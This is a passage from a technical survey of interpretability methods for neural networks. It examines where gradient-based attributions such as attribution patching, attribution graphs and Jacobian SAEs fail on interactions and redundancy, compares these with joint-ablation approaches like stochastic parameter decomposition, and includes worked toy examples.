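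The same thing happens in any MLP layer with ReLUs. Scaling every input by α, including the one that carries the bias, scales each neuron's pre-activation by α and cannot change its sign. Each neuron therefore stays on or stays off along the whole path, and the integrated gradient reduces to the slope times the activation at the endpoint. Bushnaq and colleagues use this property to save computation by evaluating only the endpoint. When both inputs to the OR unit are on, both neurons are on and the output simplifies to x₀, so the method assigns 0 to each input and the whole output of 1 to the bias.

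They also applied the endpoint shortcut to GPT-2's activation function, the GELU, which is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and found the shortcut a good approximation. The shortcut can still be poor for individual neurons. By direct calculation, when a neuron receives 3, its average slope along the path is 1.00 and its endpoint slope is 1.01. When a neuron receives −1, the average is 0.16 but the endpoint slope has the opposite sign, at −0.08. So one should check what the biases do along the path before reading an integrated-gradient score as evidence about large changes.

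### Attribution patching in language models

First-order errors are also well documented in language models, mostly through a technique called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measures the change in some output score, such as the difference between two logits. Every component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once:

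change in score ≈ (slope of the score for the activation) × (new activation − old activation)

Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything in this formula, for every component.

In an early comparison, Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a loose match between attribution patching and real patching, with an R² of 0.27 between their scores for connections between components. The line of best fit had a gradient of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But scatter alone could produce that gradient, because an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and the gradient of an ordinary best-fit line equals the correlation when both sets of scores have the same spread. Their clearest case of overestimation is a single connection for which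 they moved the activation gradually towards its new value. The effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, where the original activation lies on an almost flat part of a nonlinearity. Attention is especially prone to this. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, and one scores 6 higher than the other. Its weight is then 0.998, and the slope of the weight with respect to its score is about 0.0025. If a patch lowers that score by 8, the estimate based on the slope is that the weight falls by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88.

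To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use slopes only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it recovered most of the attention components that had been missed.

The other failure comes from cancellation and needs only a slight nonlinearity. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9 and a total of 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradients that pass through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Among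 the worst misses this corrected, two components had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain every case.

Attribution patching still makes large errors on newer models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 model-task combinations, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error of attribution patching's estimates for those components by the range of true effects.

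| Task | Combinations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification: name the person who receives something | 5 | 15% to 22% |
| Greater-than: complete a year later than one in the prompt | 4 | 7% to 44% |
| Factual recall | 5 | 42% to 69% |

The tasks are not strictly comparable. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the first task but inserted a random token in the other two, which may have changed the activations more.

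They traced most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network, not to the patched component's own activation function. The curvature of a neuron's activation function barely correlated (0.04) with the curvature of the output score for that neuron. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. A Jacobian across one MLP leaves out everything after that MLP, so it may predict the next layer's features well but the model's output poorly.

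For example, one attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect on indirect object identification, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher keeping the top 20 heads would have missed it but correctly identified the other 19, so the estimates remain useful for a first screening. A correction based on second derivatives moved the head up to 12th.

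Averaging the slope along the path of the patch should remove the error, because the integrated gradient for a single component equals the true effect. Using ten steps, Zhang and Wang reduced the error for GPT-2 on indirect object identification from 18% to 3%. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on factual recall, the error fell only from 69% to 64%. Either the slope in Pythia changes too sharply for ten steps to capture, or the estimate and the patch measure slightly different quantities.

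### AND, OR and ADDER gates in circuits

Many researchers use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the connections researchers find depend on whether they use noising or denoising. Noising starts from a normal prompt and replaces activations with ones from a corrupted prompt, while denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the normal activations. For a unit with two inputs, noising starts with both on and denoising with both off.

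Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, because removing either one switches the gate off. Denoising finds neither, because restoring only one input leaves the gate off. For an OR gate, denoising finds both inputs, because restoring either one switches the gate on, while noising finds neither, because removing only one leaves it on. Both procedures find the inputs to what Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate, where the effects add.

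They confirmed this in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads, each of which outputs 1. The AND gate was ReLU(s − 1) and the OR gate was 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the two heads' outputs. They tested attribution patching applied to connections, along with two slower methods: ACDC, which removes connections one by one, and EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep. Under noising, attribution patching found both inputs to the AND gate and neither input to the OR gate. Under denoising, it found both inputs to the OR gate and neither input to the AND gate. Where attribution patching found neither input, the slower methods found one.

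ACDC finds one input to an OR gate because it leaves earlier removals in place. Once it has removed one input, the other becomes essential. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search. Redundancy is therefore a problem for any method that scores each connection with all the others intact, whether it uses slopes or real ablations.

Measuring the slope from both starting points distinguishes the three toy gates. For AND, the slope is 1 with both inputs on and 0 with both off. For OR, it is 0 with both on and 1 with both off, and for ADDER it is 1 in both cases. Chen and colleagues' combined version of attribution patching adds the two estimates, which finds all the connections but gives AND and OR the same score, so it is better to keep the two numbers separate.

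Even measuring from two starting points can miss a connection. For example, the made-up unit ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), where s is the sum of three inputs, outputs 1 when at least two of them are on. When all three are on or all three are off, every slope is 0 and switching any single input leaves the output unchanged. Integrated gradients do attribute a third of the output to each input, because their path passes through the region where the output is rising.

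In GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues ran each method with both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on indirect object identification, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed, repeating this 30 times per component. Removing two AND connections changed the predictions about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection changed them little. Removing two ADDER connections changed them much more than removing one.

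The labels also agreed with earlier findings about the circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For instance, one head that continues repeated sequences needed input from both a head that detects duplicates and one that attends to the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, which suggests these heads act as backups for each other.

The number of gates of each type is less reliable. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while attribution patching and EdgePruning gave far fewer OR connections in the same model. A connection near the cutoff may also pass in one direction but not the other, making an ADDER connection look like an AND or OR. Chen and colleagues limit this by keeping the same number of connections in both directions, but the counts still partly depend on the method.

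They also compared circuits from 30 random seeds, counting how many connections differed between each pair. For circuits of 5,000 connections on indirect object identification, the average difference was larger with noising alone than with both directions combined:

| Method | Extra differing connections with noising alone |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 14.5 |
| ACDC | 127 |
| EdgePruning | 509.5 |

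Chen and colleagues think this supports the view that including every OR connection makes circuits more complete. But consistency is weak evidence of completeness. Attribution patching varies least between seeds, yet by their own analysis it consistently misses every OR connection under noising. Better evidence is that removing the discovered circuit from the model hurt performance more when the circuit came from both noising and denoising, with the largest gap for attribution patching. When they ran the circuits on their own, adding denoising clearly helped attribution patching but made little difference to the other two methods.

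### Frozen gates in attribution graphs

One way to avoid errors in the slopes is to build a model in which the slopes are exact. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its input it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, through a sparse layer of features. If a researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders, a connection between two features no longer runs through the MLP's neurons. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the strength of such a connection as

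(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The activation depends on the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this idea to draw attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer to a single prompt back through its features. They trained transcoders whose features can write to every later layer, for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attention patterns and the divisors in the normalization layers are still nonlinear, so the researchers froze both at their values on the prompt and computed a Jacobian that treats them as constants. Each edge's weight is the earlier feature's activation times the corresponding slope from this Jacobian.

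With everything frozen, the input to each feature, before its activation function, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges on that prompt. However, this sum leaves out the effect of the feature's own threshold. If the AND unit were a transcoder feature, its incoming edges would be 1 and 1, with −1.5 for the bias, the same numbers that integrated gradients gives with a folded bias. They explain why the feature receives 0.5 but do not show that removing either input would turn it off.

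*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses TopK transcoders that keep 1,024 features. It derives its linear edges on the assumption that TopK has selected the later feature, so the edges leave out that feature's competition with others for selection.

Freezing attention removes half of a product. Suppose a head gives a weight p to an earlier token and copies a value v from it, contributing pv. A small change in this contribution is

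p × (change in v) + v × (change in p)

and freezing the pattern deletes the second term. In a made-up case with p = 0.9 and v = 2, the graph has an edge of 1.8 from the feature that supplied v. If other features had raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the contribution would have been only 0.2 without them, yet they get no edge through this head's attention pattern. An ordinary Jacobian does include the second term, so on this point freezing discards information that the slopes contained.

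Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs show what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. They found "many cases where this limitation renders our attribution graphs essentially useless". In one case, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt".

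Another example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" largely to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", and omits the step in which the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the model and found three crucial features that seem to mark correct answers, but they could only conjecture how these features direct attention.

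The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those "can't answer" features are off, but the default graph does not include them. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair. The same comparison would reveal an input to an AND unit that a Jacobian on either prompt alone had missed.

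They also tested how well the frozen model predicts the effect of changing features. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the true effect. The errors grew considerably over later layers. They compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, and the comparison applies to the whole method. Exact edges describe the computation on the prompt, but they are only a hypothesis about what would happen if a feature changed.

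### Explaining what set the gates

Freezing remained common in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes its frozen effects as exact but notes that they omit how features influence attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats normalization, attention and the MLP nonlinearities as constants. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, leaves the causes of attention to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

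The most direct remedy is to attribute attention to pairs of features. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of its token's activations after normalization. If the activations at each token are a weighted sum of features, the score expands into one term for every combination of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors:

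(activation of the query feature) × (activation of the key feature) × (a fixed weight for the pair)

Each term is the gate x₁x₂ with a coefficient, so the expansion represents the interaction exactly, whereas single edges would lose it. The drawback is that the expansion can have many terms. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have on the order of 100 active features per token, which gives about 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. The softmax then adds further interactions, because raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others.

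A few months later, members of the same group took this approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of terms by splitting the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable subspaces. The method attributes the attention score to these subspaces, and a head attends strongly when the query and key align within one of them.

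Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. With so few pairs, one can trace the features behind an individual query and key. However, this explains the retrained model, and the original may have used its attention differently.

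## Testing a Jacobian against large and joint changes

Functions that a slope describes poorly may be rare in trained networks, so anyone who relies on a Jacobian needs to compare its predictions with what the network does when its inputs are actually changed. Farnik and colleagues did this for their Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) and concluded that slopes describe the connections between latents across an MLP well. However, they changed only one input latent at a time, so their test could not detect interactions between input latents.

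### Changing one latent at a time

Farnik and colleagues picked an input latent and an output latent that were both active on a token. They held the other input latents at their actual values and measured the output latent as they varied the chosen input latent from 0 to either 5 or 1 above its actual value, whichever was higher. The median actual value was 2.5, so for a typical latent the range included both removing it and doubling it.

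Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a straight line. The remaining 2% fitted neither, though most curved gently. JSAEs produced more straight lines than ordinary SAEs, so the penalty on slopes seems to make the function straighter as well as sparser.

They also subtracted 1 from the input latent and compared the size of the resulting change in the output latent with the size of the slope. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the two nearly agreed for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from the smallest model, 97.5% agreed, 2.1% formed a cluster with a slope near zero but a large change, and 0.4% were scattered outliers.

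The cluster comes mostly from output latents that cross their threshold. In a made-up example, an output latent has a score of 3, the strongest latent that TopK leaves out has a score of 2.995, and the output latent's slope with respect to one input latent is 0.01. Subtracting 1 from the input latent lowers the output latent's score to 2.99. It drops out of the top k and falls from 3 to 0, while the slope predicts a drop of 0.01. The MLP itself may have responded linearly.

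From these results, Farnik and colleagues argue that the Jacobian is a good proxy for the true connections, though they concede that a sparse Jacobian "does not in and of itself imply a sparse computational graph". If a curve is a straight line, its slope at any point gives the whole relationship, so a slope near zero means that even a large change has almost no effect. For a JumpReLU, the slope is correct over part of the range, and for most other curves it's roughly correct. They also measured the second derivative along each curve and found it effectively zero for the vast majority.

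Their evidence answers the common objection that the slope at a latent's current value might be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing the latent. Across a single MLP, this seems to be uncommon for latents that are already active. The test doesn't cover latents that are off. For example, an AND unit outputs zero when only one of its inputs is on, so this sampling would never select it.

### Interactions that single changes miss

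The product x₁x₂ passes both of Farnik and colleagues' tests. At (2.5, 2.5), the output is 6.25 and the slope for each input is 2.5. Subtracting 1 from x₁ gives 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, a change of exactly −2.5, as predicted. With x₂ fixed, the curve for x₁ is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero everywhere. But subtracting 1 from both inputs gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a change of −4 instead of the −5 predicted from the slopes.

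The same is true of any sum of products of different inputs, such as x₁x₂x₃ + 2x₁x₄. Each input has a linear effect when the others are fixed, so every test that changes one input at a time would succeed, however many interactions the function contains.

In an ordinary MLP, straight curves are still some evidence against interactions, because a neuron that makes two latents interact must also bend the curve for each one. This evidence is weak because the bends from several neurons can cancel while the interactions add up. For example, the difference between the two squaring neurons described earlier equals 4x₁x₂, which has no curvature in either input. A straight curve is even weaker evidence in a gated MLP, where two projections of the input multiply directly.

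Interactions that are negligible for each pair can also be large in total. Suppose 32 input latents all equal 2.5, and an output is the sum of 0.1 times each latent and 0.01 times the product of every pair. The output's slope with respect to each latent is then 0.875.

| Latents removed | Drop predicted by the slopes | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 4.38 | 4.31 |
| 32 | 70 | 39 |

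The prediction is exact for one latent and only 1.4% too high for two, but it's nearly twice the true value for all 32, because 32 latents form 496 pairs.

Farnik and colleagues' statistics suggest that latents interact. If a latent's curve is straight, its slope doesn't depend on the latent's own value, so any difference in slope between two tokens must come from the other latents or from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Across the three Pythia models, the average standard deviation of a pair's slope between tokens was 29% to 46% of the average absolute slope. This calculation is rough, since it divides one average by another and the typical pair occurs on only a few tokens. Even so, this much variation is hard to reconcile with purely additive effects.

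### Counting pairs or weighing effects

The 97.7% figure weights every pair equally, regardless of the size of its effect. Suppose the output changes by 0.01 in each matching pair and by 1 in each of the others. Per 1,000 pairs, the 977 matching ones contribute a total change of 9.77 and the other 23 contribute 23. The pairs that the Jacobian gets wrong then account for about 70% of the total change.

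The true figure could be higher because most slopes are very small. In the 410-million-parameter model, the average absolute slope across pairs was about 0.0019, so subtracting 1 from an input latent would typically change the output latent by about that much. Replacing 0.01 with 0.0019 in the example raises the share from 70% to 93%. Both percentages depend on the assumed change of 1 in the other pairs, so they only illustrate the problem.

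A better summary is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute change:

error share = Σ |predicted change − actual change| / Σ |actual change|

If the slopes predict the small changes exactly and miss the large ones entirely, the error share in the first example is 70%, even though 97.7% of the pairs match.

However, some of that error may come from the SAE's TopK cutoff rather than the network, since Li found that removing a single latent often changes which latents a later SAE selects. Computing the error share for both the output latents and their scores before TopK helps separate the two sources. If the error is large only for the latents, the cutoff is the cause.

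### Changing two latents together

To detect an interaction between two input latents, a researcher has to change both and compare the result with the separate changes. Write E₁ and E₂ for the changes in the output when only one latent moves, and E₁₂ for the change when both move. The interaction for these particular changes is

I = E₁₂ − E₁ − E₂

This is the four-point difference from the definition of additivity. If the latents move by δ₁ and δ₂ and their slopes are J₁ and J₂, the error of the first-order prediction splits into three parts:

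E₁₂ − (J₁δ₁ + J₂δ₂) = (E₁ − J₁δ₁) + (E₂ − J₂δ₂) + I

The terms in brackets are the errors that a one-at-a-time test can find. The table applies this to three made-up functions at (2.5, 2.5), where every slope is 2.5, with 1 subtracted from one input or both.

| Function | Change from one input | Change from both | Error from each input alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ | −2.5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
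| x₁x₂ | −2.5 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | −2 | −4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The product and the sum of squares have the same slopes and respond identically when both inputs change. Only changing one input at a time shows that the product contains an interaction and the sum of squares doesn't, so a test needs both single and joint changes.

For a pair of SAEs on either side of an MLP, the procedure could be as follows.

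1. Sample tokens, and on each one list the active input latents. With k = 32, there are 496 pairs.
2. Run the MLP once unchanged, once for each latent changed alone, and once for each pair changed together. That takes 529 runs per token, and every run gives the effect on all the output latents at once.
3. Add each change to the real activations, by moving along the latent's decoder column, so that the hidden neurons start from where they actually are.
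4. Compute I for every pair, and compare its total size with the total size of the joint changes.
5. Repeat the measurement for the same pair of latents on other tokens, where different latents are active.
6. Change larger random groups of latents, since many small interactions may add up.

Step 5 matters because a third latent may control the interaction, as in x₁x₂x₃. Some of the tokens should have an input latent that starts at zero and is turned on by the test, since a conjunction would be visible there. With a TopK SAE, the researcher should add the new latent after the TopK step. Otherwise it may push out the weakest active latent, and the result would mix the effects of both changes.

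The changes should also stay within values that occur in real data. For example, subtracting 1 from a latent at 0.6 gives −0.4, but SAE activations are never negative, so Farnik and colleagues excluded negative values from their curves. In a joint change, the two new values may each be common but never occur together. One solution is to take both values from another token in the dataset on which both latents are active. An interaction that appears only for combinations absent from the data may still help predict how the model responds to an intervention, but it is weak evidence about how the model processes ordinary text. It is therefore best to report such interactions separately from those that appear within the data.

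### Fitting linear and quadratic maps

Another approach is to fit a simple function to the MLP over many inputs and measure how much of the MLP's output it leaves unexplained. In an informal experiment from 2023, a researcher fitted a linear map and a small MLP from the SAE features before each MLP in the smallest Pythia model to the SAE features after it. The linear map's normalized loss was within 0.001 of the small MLP's for 78% of the output features in one layer and for 96% to 99.1% in the four others. The threshold was fairly arbitrary, and many of the features with the largest gaps had extreme activations on the first few tokens of a text.

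One of the fitted equations shows why a good linear fit doesn't rule out interactions. It modeled an output feature as a weighted sum of three input features, which fired on the words "former", "old" and "young", with weights of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10. The researcher described this as a weighted OR. A sum and an OR differ only when at least two inputs are active, and the data would contain few such cases because a token is normally only one of these words.

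Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, calculate the best linear and quadratic approximations from the weights, on the assumption that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The best linear approximation βᵀx + α has the usual least-squares solution:

β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]

α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x]

The difficult part is the covariance between the input and the output of each neuron's nonlinearity. A result called Stein's lemma simplifies it for Gaussian inputs:

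Cov(φ(zᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(zᵢ, xⱼ) E[φ′(zᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is the input to neuron i, and E[φ′(zᵢ)] is that neuron's average slope. For a ReLU neuron, the average slope is simply the probability that it's on. Substituting this into the formula for β gives

βᵀ = W₂ E[φ′(z)] W₁

where E[φ′(z)] is a diagonal matrix of average slopes. The right-hand side is the MLP's Jacobian averaged over the inputs. So for Gaussian inputs, the signed mean of the Jacobian gives the coefficients of the best possible linear approximation, and the variance this approximation leaves unexplained shows how much of the MLP's behaviour the average Jacobian misses.

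The quadratic version adds every product xᵢxⱼ, including squares, as an extra variable in the regression. It can therefore represent interactions between two inputs, but not among three or more.

Belrose and Rigg tested both approximations on an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They evaluated the fits on samples from a mixture of Gaussians matched to the ten digits. People find these samples hard to tell from real MNIST images. The variance that the linear approximation failed to explain began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic approximation's unexplained variance stayed nearly constant. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the MLP's outputs. The network had apparently learned something that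 second-order terms could mostly express but the average slope could not.

This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from interactions, because the quadratic terms include squares. A further fit that kept the squares but dropped the mixed products would separate their contributions. The answer would also depend on the choice of features, which here were pixels.

The linear approximation still helped identify what the network relies on. When Belrose and Rigg removed its four most important directions from the test images, the MLP's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten directions from the 784-dimensional images left the MLP no better than chance, although people could still read the digits. A first-order summary can therefore identify important input directions even when it poorly describes how they combine.

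It's not clear how far these results extend to language models. Belrose and Rigg also derived formulas for gated MLPs, but did not test their method on a transformer. SAE latents are mostly zero and occasionally large, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. The quadratic approximation also takes a lot of compute. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and so 307,720 distinct products of two pixels. Even at that size, solving the regression for the Gaussian mixture took too much compute, so Belrose and Rigg started from the solution for a simpler distribution and improved it by gradient descent.

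Like the count of matching pairs, all such fits can miss rare interactions. Explained variance is an average over inputs, so a conjunction that controls the output on one input in 10,000 may hardly affect it. Although a poor linear fit is good evidence that slopes are inadequate, a good fit is therefore much weaker evidence that they are sufficient.

### From gradient attributions to random joint ablation

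The same choice between slopes and joint changes arose in parameter decomposition. This method splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that sum to the original weights, with as few components as possible needed on any one input. It therefore requires a way to decide which ones those are.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. To decide which components to keep for an input, APD scores every component using the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. It then adds up the k highest-scoring components, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Braun and colleagues chose gradients to save compute, because an exact answer would need a forward pass for every possible combination of ablations, and 20 components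 have over a million.

They acknowledged that this first-order approximation becomes unreliable where slopes are small, as in a saturated softmax, and suggested that integrated gradients or learned masks could replace it.

Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with learned masks. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, each of which reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. For every subcomponent, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

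m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If g is 0, its strength can be anything from 0 to 1. SPD masks all the subcomponents at once and trains the masked network to match the original output. A separate penalty pushes every g towards 0. Calling a subcomponent unimportant thus amounts to a prediction that the output will survive its removal, alone or together with any other subcomponents that also have low importance.

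When both inputs to the OR unit are on, joint masking can detect the redundancy that slopes and single ablations miss. If SPD gave each input an importance of 0 and masked the inputs as it masks subcomponents, the masks would add up to less than 1 half the time and the output would drop, so training would have to raise the importance of at least one input. The importances would still not show that the inputs are redundant, because an importance of 1 for one input and 0 for the other keeps the output intact.

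Bushnaq and colleagues give three main reasons for abandoning APD:

- **Memory.** Each APD component is as large as the whole network, whereas a rank-one subcomponent needs only two vectors.
- **The choice of k.** APD needs the number of active components in advance, and its results were very sensitive to that number.
- **Poor attributions.** If the gradients select the wrong components, training teaches those components the wrong function.

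The memory argument follows directly from the design. The argument about attributions is sound in principle and agrees with the errors in attribution patching described earlier. But Bushnaq and colleagues' experiments don't test it separately, because SPD changed the attributions, the selection rule, the shape of the components and the training penalties at once. They present their explanations for SPD's greater robustness as hypotheses.

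They also trace two APD errors to other causes. In a toy model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components where SPD found a single block, which they attribute to a poor choice of k. In a different toy model, APD's components were about 10% too small, while SPD's were within about 1% of the correct size. They attribute the shrinkage to APD's penalty on complex components. The toy models in the comparison contain no softmax, so softmax saturation cannot explain APD's difficulties there, but inactive ReLUs could still have produced misleading slopes. The results show that SPD works better than APD on these models, but not how much of the improvement comes from dropping gradients.

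Random joint ablation can also miss an output's dependence on redundant inputs. Suppose several such inputs are all on, the output is their sum capped at 1, and each input is multiplied by an independent random mask between 0 and 1. The more inputs there are, the less often the masks lower the output and reveal the dependence.

| Redundant inputs | Share of random masks that lower the output | Average drop in the output |
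|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.001 |

Setting every mask to 0 would lower the output by 1 in all three cases. With five inputs, the average drop is so small that the importance penalty could easily outweigh it, and SPD might rate all five as unimportant.

A later version of the method, VPD, searches for harmful combinations directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) chose the masks adversarially, to damage the output as much as possible, and trained the subcomponents to withstand them. They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whereas the SPD paper had covered only toy models. After ablations had determined which subcomponents matter, they still used gradient attributions to graph how those subcomponents interact.

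## Separating sparse connections from inactive neurons

A Jacobian may have few large entries because most features in the earlier layer have no connection to most features in the later one, or because most of the neurons between them are off on that input. A short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls these two properties circuit sparsity, in which most features have no connection to most others, and activation sparsity, in which each feature is active only occasionally. Researchers use Jacobian sparsity, the share of Jacobian entries that are zero or below a stated threshold, as a stand-in for circuit sparsity, but it also depends on activation sparsity.

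### The Jacobian of a ReLU MLP

The closed form for an MLP's Jacobian has a diagonal matrix of neuron slopes in the middle. With ReLUs, this matrix holds a 1 for each active neuron, whose input is positive, and a 0 for the rest, as *The Backpropagation algorithm for a math student* (2023) sets out. Call it D. Without the SAEs, the closed form is then

J = W₂ D W₁

For output k and input feature i, this means

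Jₖᵢ = Σ (W₂)ₖⱼ (W₁)ⱼᵢ, summed over the active neurons j

A Jacobian entry is a sum over only the active neurons, each of which adds its weight from the input feature times its weight to the output.

The effect of inactive neurons on the Jacobian depends on where the map ends. If it ends at the hidden neurons, the Jacobian is D W₁. Row j contains the slopes of neuron j, and it equals row j of W₁ when the neuron is on and is all zeros when the neuron is off. So if W₁ is dense, meaning that none of its weights are zero, the zero rows correspond exactly to the inactive neurons, and Jacobian sparsity equals activation sparsity.

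For the whole MLP, zero Jacobian entries and inactive neurons don't match up directly, because W₂ mixes the neurons' rows. An entry is zero only if every neuron linking the feature to the output is off, or if the active neurons' contributions cancel. Because of cancellation, turning a neuron off can make a zero entry nonzero. Suppose two neurons each read a feature with a weight of 1, and the output subtracts one neuron from the other. The entry is 0 when both neurons are on, but 1 or −1 when only one is on.

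Inactivity limits the rank of J, its number of linearly independent rows, to at most the number of active neurons. With a single active neuron, all the outputs have proportional slopes, but every entry of J can still be nonzero.

| Map | Jacobian | Effect of an inactive ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden neurons | D W₁ | Makes one row zero |
| Input to MLP output | W₂ D W₁ | Removes one term from every entry |
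| Input latents to output latents | W_enc W₂ D W₁ W_dec | Removes one term from every entry |
| The same, with a skip connection | W_enc (I + W₂ D W₁) W_dec | Removes one term, but leaves the skip path unchanged |

The last row omits normalization. Fillingham and colleagues note that the Jacobian with a skip connection is the sum of the Jacobians of two paths. If every neuron were off, the slope between two active latents would still be the dot product of the input latent's decoder column and the output latent's encoder row.

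With TopK SAEs, inactive latents already make every Jacobian entry outside a k × k block exactly zero. Inactive neurons affect the entries inside the block, and their number, unlike k, can vary between tokens, layers and models.

### Two worked examples

Both examples are made up. In the first, four neurons read two inputs, each of which is either 1 or −1:

- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
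- ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1)

Every neuron is connected to both inputs, but only one neuron is on at a time. At (1, 1), for instance, the neurons receive 1, −1, −1 and −3. Three of the four rows of the Jacobian from the inputs to the neurons are therefore zero for every input pair. But each neuron is on for one of the four possible input pairs, so no row is always zero.

Now let an output add up the four neurons with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4.

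| Input | Zero rows in D W₁ | Slopes of the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 of 4 | 1, 1 |
| (1, −1) | 3 of 4 | 2, −2 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 of 4 | −3, 3 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 of 4 | −4, −4 |

The Jacobian of the whole MLP has no zeros on any of these inputs, even though three quarters of the neurons are off.

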